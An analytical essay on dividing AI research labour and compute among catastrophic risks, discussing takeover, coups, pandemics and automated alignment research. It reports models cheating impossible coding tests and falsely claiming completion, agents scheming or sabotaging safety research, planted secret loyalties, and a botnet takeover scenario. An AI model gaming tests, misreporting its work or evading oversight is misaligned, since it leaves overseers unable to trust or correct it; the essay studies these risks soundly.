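AI could also damage public debate before anyone can use AI to protect it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that governments and others spend around $10 billion a year on propaganda, and companies spend hundreds of billions on digital advertising, so there is plenty of money for persuasive AI. They still expect AI to improve people's reasoning overall. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The order in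 which these uses arrive therefore matters a lot, and developers can influence it by choosing what to build first.

Sometimes people can postpone a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now. Few people would lose anything by signing it, and governments could later use superintelligence to think about how to divide the resources of other stars.

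### Opportunities that close early

A problem that won't arise for years may still have an early deadline. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect the size of the drone army a country builds in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on space by around 2027, and the last significant one has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

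But the option-value argument for waiting is that negotiators who don't yet understand a technology may set bad precedents, which last as long as good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by suggesting conditional rules that would apply only once very rapid AI progress has begun or the space economy has grown to 1% of the Earth's.

Other deadlines come from time lags. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that much. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, who needs a full day to greet another tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Elected officials serve for years, so voters may choose the people who will govern superintelligence long before it exists.

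People also don't think faster when technology speeds up. If the events of the last century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's remaining deadline is the moment when people learn who will hold power. Until then, people are behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing one's own position. The United States and China could each promise that if it reached superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think each country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources than a 20% chance of having everything. Both options give a country 20% on average,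 so it would prefer the guarantee only if the first 20% is worth more to it than later 20% shares are on average. That is plausible if the country wants wealth, but less so if its leader wants to dominate. The countries would have to make the deal before either one wins, because the winner would no longer have this reason to agree to it.

It still seems uncertain who will win the AI race, because leads are short. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The harder problem is that the winner could break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making commitments credible would be very challenging.

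Employees of AI companies will lose influence too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. They would have to do this before AI can do their jobs.

Most of these early tasks need diplomats, legislators, voters or employees, and AI agents can do little of the work. These tasks are urgent, but they don't compete much with takeover research for compute.

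### When the help comes, how good it is and who gets it

Researchers can also make AI help arrive sooner by collecting good data in a field, defining its open questions precisely and building the software that lets agents work on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that gaining even a few months could matter, because the help might then arrive before the problem. AI agents could do much of this preparation now.

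AI help also has to reach decision-makers. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Governments can revise those rules and train their staff in advance. Getting officials to listen will be harder, since many already choose advisers for loyalty and might ignore a superintelligent adviser that told them something unwelcome.

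The quality of the advice depends partly on choices developers make now. An AI adviser could flatter a politician and help with any scheme, or it could challenge the politician's views and refuse to help with a power grab. Suppose a developer tells a system to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that might be unconstitutional. The developer needs to decide in advance how sure the system must be before it refuses. Earlier work on this question would make a coup harder.

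If only company executives or one government had superintelligent advice, nobody else could easily hold them to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse want wide access to such advice, except for dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons. Publishing a model's weights would give the widest access but make that exception hard to enforce.

### Five dangers compared

The table rates five risks by how irreversible they are, how soon they could begin, and how long the remedy takes to build. Every rating is a judgment, because nobody has measured most of these things.

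| Danger | Finality | When it could begin | Lead time of the remedy | Can the work wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Very high if worldwide | Perhaps within a few years | Unknown, probably years | No, apart from some well-defined problems |
| Engineered pandemic | Low on average, high for a few possible pathogens | Now, and more likely if AI helps attackers | Days or months for designs, years for factories and stockpiles | Some design work can, building can't |
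| AI-enabled coup | Low in one country, much higher if worldwide | Probably before a takeover | Months for audits, years for laws | No |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Unknown | It may have begun | Years or decades | Some of it, but measurement can't |
| Mass unemployment | Low | Unknown, and at different times in different jobs | Weeks for payments, years for new skills | Much of it, if payment systems exist |

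Takeover research can't wait because no one knows when the danger will arrive or how long the research will take, and the research may not be finished in time. The exception is problems that already have good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' agents made progress on those within hours, and later agents will probably make progress faster and more cheaply. Developers still need solutions for the models they use today, but they lose little by waiting to solve these problems for future models.

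In a pandemic, designing a vaccine is already the quick part. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because regulators had to give 15 days' notice. Better AI can't save much time on design when it takes only days. It might shorten trials by picking better candidates, but factories, stockpiles of masks and quicker approval procedures have to be ready beforehand.

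Protections against coups have to exist before the tools that would make a coup possible. A law on who may command military AI is of little use once someone has seized control of it. Researchers already know how to plant hidden behavior in a model, so they could start testing audits for secret loyalties within months. They need to do this before a disloyal model helps build its successors.

Better AI might arrive in time to help with a slow loss of human influence, for example by showing legislators what a complicated law would do. But if officials don't record figures such as how many people a tax office needs to run without AI in 2026, they can't go back and collect them later, and will have nothing to compare new figures with.

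Mass unemployment would do lasting harm to many workers, but a government can respond quickly if it has a working system for paying people. In 2020 the first American relief payments went out about two weeks after Congress authorized them. Many people who applied to state unemployment offices waited far longer, partly because some offices used decades-old software. So governments should fix their payment systems now. Retraining takes years, but it makes sense to delay some of it because nobody knows which skills will still be useful.

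### What a slower frontier would change

All of these judgments assume some pace of AI progress, and in late 2026 the heads of two leading companies proposed changing it. In a September essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, and that democratic countries coordinate on standards and speed, then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time, which is why he wanted companies to set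 voluntary standards in the meantime.

On November 30 Amodei published principles for a law that would let regulators block a model's training, release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A new model could not be used to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, but safety work would be exempt. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power but gave no figures for the thresholds.

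The waiting period restricts only work on the next frontier models, so a company could still use its new model to study alignment, design vaccines or advise a government. Safety researchers would get a head start, and other help would arrive on time. By contrast, delaying a model's training, as Anthropic has done, also delays the help that model could give. The head start is risky, though, because the newest model is the one people understand least, and a misaligned model could do great damage by sabotaging safety research.

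Slower AI progress would postpone takeover and the more ambitious kinds of coup, since both need more capable AI. A law that takes three years to pass might then be ready in time. Slower progress would not postpone dangers that today's models already allow, and people would face those for longer without better AI to help. The experts surveyed in 2025 estimated the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.4% with safeguards and 1.5% without. If better AI could have removed that risk, a two-year delay would add about 1 to 3 percentage points to the total risk. But the delay would also postpone attackers' access to more capable models, so the overall risk could rise or fall. In either case, pandemic defenses that don't depend on future AI would become more valuable.

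How much time the proposals would add is disputed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude follow once full self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly within the year or two that Amodei asked for in September. Anthropic calls its wait a first small step, but by Amodei's own standard Häggström is right that it is too short.

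Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If he is right about the size of the American lead, a slowdown of more than 6 to 12 months would postpone the dangers only if China slowed down too. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggested starting rapid progress earlier to spread it over more time. It is probably too late for that, since Amodei thinks AI is already starting to improve itself across the industry.

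OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed the proposal that the company published on the same day as Amodei's principles. They want safeguards at each threshold and limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they warned that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Altman added that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

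If they are right, solving alignment would not make it safe to hand every other problem to superintelligence. People would have to rely on AI that stays within the limits. That AI might be able to design vaccines or check compliance with a treaty, but nobody knows whether it could repair a society in which people had lost most of their influence. The limits are also uncertain. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce them and what part governments would play, and that outsiders can't verify the company's figures for perplexity, the measure it would use to set the limits. Until someone settles those questions, a government that puts off preparing for pandemics or coups is relying on AI whose abilities and arrival date nobody can predict.

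## From a ranking to a division of labor

A company has to divide its AI research labor among several dangers that need work now. Ranking them by how irreversible they are would put takeover first, but it wouldn't show how much labor each danger should get. To decide that, the company has to estimate what one more hour of work on each danger would achieve.

### The value of one more block of labor

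Suppose the company hands out its labor in equal blocks of, say, 1,000 agent-weeks. The marginal value of a block, meaning the expected loss it prevents, is

*p* × *k* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)*w*]

- *p* is the probability that the catastrophe happens without the extra work.
- *k* is the fraction of that probability that the block removes.
- *s* is the finality of the catastrophe.
- *w* is how bad the catastrophe is if people recover from it, as a fraction of how bad a permanent loss is.

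Multiplying *p* by *k* gives how much the block lowers the catastrophe's probability. The term in brackets is how bad the catastrophe is on average, where a permanent catastrophe counts in full and one that people recover from counts only *w*.

The numbers in this table are invented. The last three columns give the value of the first block in ten-thousandths of a permanent loss.

| Danger | *p* | *k* | *s* | Value if *w* = 0 | Value if *w* = 0.1 | Value if *w* = 0.5 |
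|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 5% | 1% | 0.9 | 4.50 | 4.55 | 4.75 |
| Engineered pandemic | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 1.25 | 3.63 | 13.13 |
| Human power grab | 4% | 4% | 0.4 | 6.40 | 7.36 | 11.20 |

Takeover has by far the highest finality, but it doesn't lead in any of these columns. At *w* = 0.1 the first block does the most good against power grabs, because on these numbers it removes four times as large a share of that risk as of takeover risk. At *w* = 0.5 it does the most good against the pandemic.

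The right value of *w* depends on what a person thinks matters. Someone who counts only people alive today might choose 0.1 for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of them. Someone who counts the whole future, as Parfit did, would choose a value close to zero. In this example, even a person who cared only about permanent losses would start with power grabs rather than takeover.

Finality has a limited effect on the result because the part in brackets always lies between *w* and 1. At *w* = 0.1, the most final danger can count at most ten times as much as the least final one, and at *w* = 0.5 at most twice as much. If takeover were certain to be permanent, the value of its first block would rise only from 4.55 to 5. By contrast, takeover would rank first if a block removed 1.7% of the risk instead of 1%. Ranking by finality gives the right order when *p* and *k* are the same for every danger,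 but nobody has shown that they are.

### Dividing several blocks

The first hours on a neglected problem usually achieve more than later ones. Suppose *k* halves with each block assigned to a danger, and the company has four blocks to assign at *w* = 0.1. The first goes to power grabs (7.36), the second to takeover (4.55), the third to power grabs again (now 3.68), and the last to the pandemic (3.63). Together they prevent 19.2, compared with 8.5 if all four went to takeover.

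Under the same assumption, eight blocks used entirely on takeover would prevent 9.1, less than half of what four well-divided blocks would prevent. So a company that doubled its safety budget but spent it all on one danger could achieve less than a smaller company that spread its labor across several.

This conclusion depends on the halving. If *k* stayed constant, all four blocks should go to power grabs, where they would prevent 29.4. If research on a danger produced nothing until it had received three blocks, the 1, 1, 2 split would prevent nothing. New fields can be like this, because researchers may need to build tools and tests before they get results.

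### The least certain inputs

Of the four inputs, *k* is the least known. Forecasters disagree about *p* by a factor of about eight for extinction from AI, but nobody has published any credible estimate of how much of the takeover risk 1,000 agent-weeks would remove. Chen and colleagues measured how far their agents closed the gap on benchmarks, but no one knows how to convert that into a change in the probability of a takeover. For pandemics, *s* is also very uncertain, since the forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply values from 1% to 33%.

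A company should use its average estimate of *k*, which can be very different from the most likely value. If takeover research has a 90% chance of removing 0.1% of the risk per block and a 10% chance of removing 10%, the average is about 1.1%, although the research will probably remove only 0.1%. This is a good reason to fund some approaches that will probably fail. It is also a reason to spend the first hours learning which approaches work, since that information has option value. The estimate should leave out anything that later AI could do just as well in time.

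The choice of *w* is a value judgment that more evidence can't settle, so a company that publishes a division of labor without stating its *w* has left out part of its reasoning.

### Why ranking dangers one at a time goes wrong

Even with perfect estimates for each danger, deciding about each one separately and combining the decisions can produce the wrong plan. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) asked which catastrophes a society should prevent when prevention is expensive enough to make everyone noticeably poorer. They measured the benefit of preventing a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avoid it.

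In one of their examples, preventing the first of three catastrophes is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Preventing either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. The best plan is to prevent the second and third and live with the risk of the first. This holds even though society should choose the first if it could prevent only one, and preventing all three would be better than preventing the first alone. After paying to prevent the second and third, society has 64% of its consumption left. Preventing the first as well would leave it with 43%, and the added safety would not be worth that further loss.

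Martin and Pindyck also tried rough numbers for seven real dangers, including a "mega-virus", nuclear terrorism and a climate catastrophe. Each was worth preventing on its own, but preventing all seven was not the best plan at either level of risk aversion they compared. With relative risk aversion of 2, the best plan left out climate and earthquakes. With relative risk aversion of 4, it included climate but left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They call the estimates speculative, and their model can't handle a catastrophe that is too likely to destroy nearly all consumption, so it is of little use for studying extinction.

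Their result also depends on prevention being expensive. The ordinary rule of funding whatever is worth more than it costs usually works when projects are small compared with the economy, as even a large company's safety research is. But a few research programs can use up the company's whole budget, and then the rule can fail. Suppose a company has four blocks. A takeover program needs three and prevents 12 units of loss, or 4 per block. A pandemic program and a power-grab program need two each and prevent 7 each, or 3.5 per block. The takeover program prevents the most loss both in total and per block, but choosing it leaves one block, which is not enough for either of the others. Choosing those two instead prevents 14 units.

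The value of preventing one danger also depends on the others. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the threat of a second catastrophe makes it more worthwhile to prevent the first, as long as relative risk aversion is above 1. In a simple version with two catastrophes that would each halve future consumption, society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent one if the other were also coming, and 33% if it weren't. For permanent losses the effect reverses, because saving the future from a pandemic is worth less the more likely a takeover is to destroy it anyway. A takeover probability of around 5% would reduce the value of pandemic work only slightly, while 50% would halve it.

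Some work reduces two risks at once. Martin and Pindyck treat nuclear and biological terrorism as one catastrophe when the same policy prevents both. The formula can account for such work by adding the two benefits. Suppose a block of audits for hidden goals and secret loyalties removes 0.5% of the takeover risk and 3% of the power-grab risk. At *w* = 0.1, the block is worth 2.3 for takeover and 5.5 for power grabs, or 7.8 in total. This is more than the best block in the table, even though more specialized work would do more to reduce either risk.

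The same sum can include the harm done when alignment research makes power grabs easier. If a block of alignment research worth 4.55 against takeover also made power grabs 1% more likely, the harm would be 1.8 and the net value about 2.7. A company with a separate budget for each danger would probably undervalue the audits and overvalue the alignment research, because no team would be responsible for counting how its work affected the other dangers.

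### Work that AI can do well

Because *k* depends on how much useful work an AI system can do in a block, it varies as much between tasks as between dangers. Carlsmith (2025) makes the broadest case for using AI labor, an approach he calls "AI for AI safety". He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of even more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next generation safe, measure its risks and slow development when necessary. He expects safety work to fall behind quickly if only the first loop gets large amounts of AI labor.

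His list of uses extends beyond alignment research. AI could find and fix security holes, watch for escaped AI systems, detect attempts to manipulate people, and help governments negotiate and verify agreements. For biological attacks, he mentions cheap diagnostic tests, disease surveillance, protective equipment, vaccine development and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that may kill airborne germs without harming people. He presents these mainly as defenses against AI systems trying to take over, but most would work equally well against human attackers. This makes the choice between working on takeover and working on misuse less stark, since some of the same work would address both.

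Carlsmith also notes that AI may become useful for different tasks at different times, so it might help people negotiate before it can do good alignment research. The division of labor would then need to change over time. A company could start by giving more labor to the tasks AI can already do, then shift it to others as new models become better at them.

He takes three objections most seriously. People may be unable to tell whether the work is good. AI systems that want power may deliberately do bad safety work while doing good work on everything else. And AI capable enough to help might also be capable enough to take over.

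The first objection matters most for dividing labor, since people can check some kinds of research far more easily than others. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes three kinds. In the first, people only need to check whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. The second is ordinary science, which is harder to judge, but researchers can test its predictions. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people can only think about an argument and look for flaws, and they often disagree for centuries.

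He is fairly optimistic about alignment research that resembles ordinary science. Researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat an experiment at computer speed, which biologists can't do with a living brain. These experiments often need much less compute than experiments meant to make models more capable. He would use this research to find better ways to check conceptual alignment research. For example, a developer could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. If they could, the same method might help people judge research that nobody can test directly.

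### Research that looks right and isn't

Several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, doubt that this will be enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI-run alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents doing the research are honest.

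They are concerned with the final step. Before releasing a model, a developer needs an overall estimate of the chance that the model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. No experiment measures this directly, because nobody can safely give the model a chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to run substitute tests, judge how relevant each one is and combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

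Combining the results is difficult because they may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies find no scheming, and each would miss it 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 6 in a million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and would all miss scheming if it were false, the chance is at least 10%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce studies faster than anyone can trace the connections between them.

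AI mistakes may also be harder to see than human ones. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those people don't notice. Some will be errors that no human would make. In one hypothetical case, an agent testing a model for scheming reveals the test to the model by naming a file "scheming_test.py". The paper also cites developers' reports on current models. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples.

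In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. A mistake in a safety estimate for a very powerful AI may not be corrected in time, because the developer might discover it only after releasing the model.

If Bowkis and colleagues are right, *k* can be negative. Suppose a block of AI-run safety research usually removes 1% of the takeover risk, but one time in 20 it falsely reassures a company, which then releases a dangerous model and raises the risk by 30%. On average, the block increases the risk by about 0.55%. This should most worry people who put takeover first because it is irreversible, since irreversibility also makes a misleading result so harmful.

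Carlsmith accepts that the overall safety judgment is partly conceptual, but hopes that people can make it without much help from AI until automated research has improved the methods for checking. The two positions are compatible for much of the work. Agents could run thousands of experiments, search for security holes and build tests while people made the final judgment. The disagreement is about how much evidence people can combine before they have to trust an AI's summary of it. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are easy to catch, so the warning is stronger for future models than for today's.

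Even when work has a clear score, the score can miss problems. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their agents' improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which companies routinely do. They checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method might have damaged other abilities.

Bowkis and colleagues also count deciding which research directions get resources as a task that is hard to supervise. A company therefore can't safely rely on an AI to decide how to divide AI labor. The AI's proposal might look sensible, but nobody would have a reliable way to score it.

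### Factories, trials and other limits

People can check pandemic defenses more easily than alignment, because a test can show whether a filter stops particles. But as with the Covid-19 vaccines, factories and clinical trials may limit progress more than ideas do. If AI agents design five better masks and no company builds a factory to make them, the risk barely falls, so a funder might do more good by paying for a factory than for more designs.

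Security has similar limits. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, argues that companies should start automating safety work immediately. It also says that individual improvements to hardware or physical security may take months or years, however much thinking AI contributes, and that an organization's habits change about as slowly. The post expects established procedures to be automated before research itself. Agents could soon do much of the technical work of building tests and monitoring other AI systems, while people still work out which threats to look for.

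The following table applies these points to six kinds of work. The ratings are judgments.

| Work | Dangers it addresses | Can people check the result? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing security holes | Takeover, misuse, power grabs | Mostly | Getting everyone to install the fixes |
| Monitoring agents for bad behavior | Takeover | Partly, by planting known violations | Realistic test environments |
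| Auditing for secret loyalties | Takeover, power grabs | Partly, by planting a loyalty and seeing if the audit finds it | Outsiders' access to models |
| Judging whether a new model is safe overall | Takeover | Poorly | Expert human judgment |
| Designing vaccines, tests and filters | Pandemics | Yes, but often slowly | Trials, factories and stockpiles |
| Measuring loss of human influence | Structural disruption | Poorly | Government records and agreement on what to measure |

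On this evidence, a developer should give AI much of the work in the first three rows now, because people can check at least part of it and most of it helps with more than one danger. But the developer should keep people in charge of the overall safety judgment. For vaccines, a small amount of AI labor may be enough until there is more production capacity.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to prevent AI takeover by working out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The team's goal included building an automated alignment researcher, so this was also an early plan for using AI research labor.

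The team did not get the compute, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article that cites about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team's budget never came close to 20% and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

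The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One of the people Kahn interviewed said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute doubled every year, OpenAI could have kept the pledge while giving the team only 1.25% of that total four years later.

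After Leike left, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would keep increasing its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing the models it was developing over theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. This emphasis moved effort away from the danger that the company had said could lead to human extinction, though it may have reflected a reasonable view of where research was most productive.

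### What companies have committed since

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical, and the estimate doesn't oblige the company to devote the same share to safety next year.

The 12% figure is harder to interpret because news reports describe it differently. EconoTimes reports it as the share of Anthropic's research compute used for AI-driven research, whether or not that research concerned safety. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources go to safety monitoring, depending on the task. If 12% is instead the share of AI-run research devoted to safety, Anthropic is directing its AI labor toward safety at about twice its overall rate. If EconoTimes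 is right, the figure doesn't show how much AI labor goes to safety.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company's new monitoring would increase its computing needs by about 20%. This does not fulfill OpenAI's 20% commitment from 2023, because monitoring catches misbehavior by models the company is already running and is not research on how to make future models safe.

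In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that companies disclose how they allocate compute. None of these figures is broken down by risk, and adding that breakdown would let outsiders see which risk a company treats as most urgent.

Checking such a breakdown would be difficult. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job they run, with its purpose and chip-hours, then publish totals. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than all the compute Anthropic uses for safety, which is 6% of its research compute alone. Auditors would find it even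 harder to decide whether an experiment was about takeover or misuse, since many experiments are about both.

### Finding more compute for safety

A company could also avoid some of the hard choices by giving safety research more compute, which has to come from either customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models this choice. Taking compute from capability research delays more powerful models, which gives safety researchers extra time but also delays the better services those models would provide. Taking it from customers leaves the schedule unchanged. So the company gives up less by taking compute from customers when the next models would greatly improve what customers get, and by taking it from capability research when they wouldn't.

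If development at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, Gan's baseline lowers that to 51% by taking compute from customers, taking more early on. It lowers a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. These results assume that additional safety compute reduces the danger at a particular rate, which is the same unknown as *k*. The model also treats safety as a single activity, so it doesn't help divide the compute between dangers.

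Gan also finds that committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless the research also makes AI more capable. This counts in favor of pledges like OpenAI's, provided they define the share precisely. A company could commit to a total and still move labor between risks as it learned more about what worked.

### What funders can add

Funders outside the companies have announced sums of money, which are easier to check than shares of compute. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners started the Alignment Project with £15 million. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI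 resilience", which is closer to protecting society against misuse than to preventing AI takeover.

At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues reported, $40 million would run at most about 1,100 agents around the clock for a year, while Anthropic alone runs around 30,000. Outside funders can't match that volume, so they can probably do more good by funding work that companies have little reason to do or a conflict of interest in doing, such as audits for secret loyalties to a company's own leaders.
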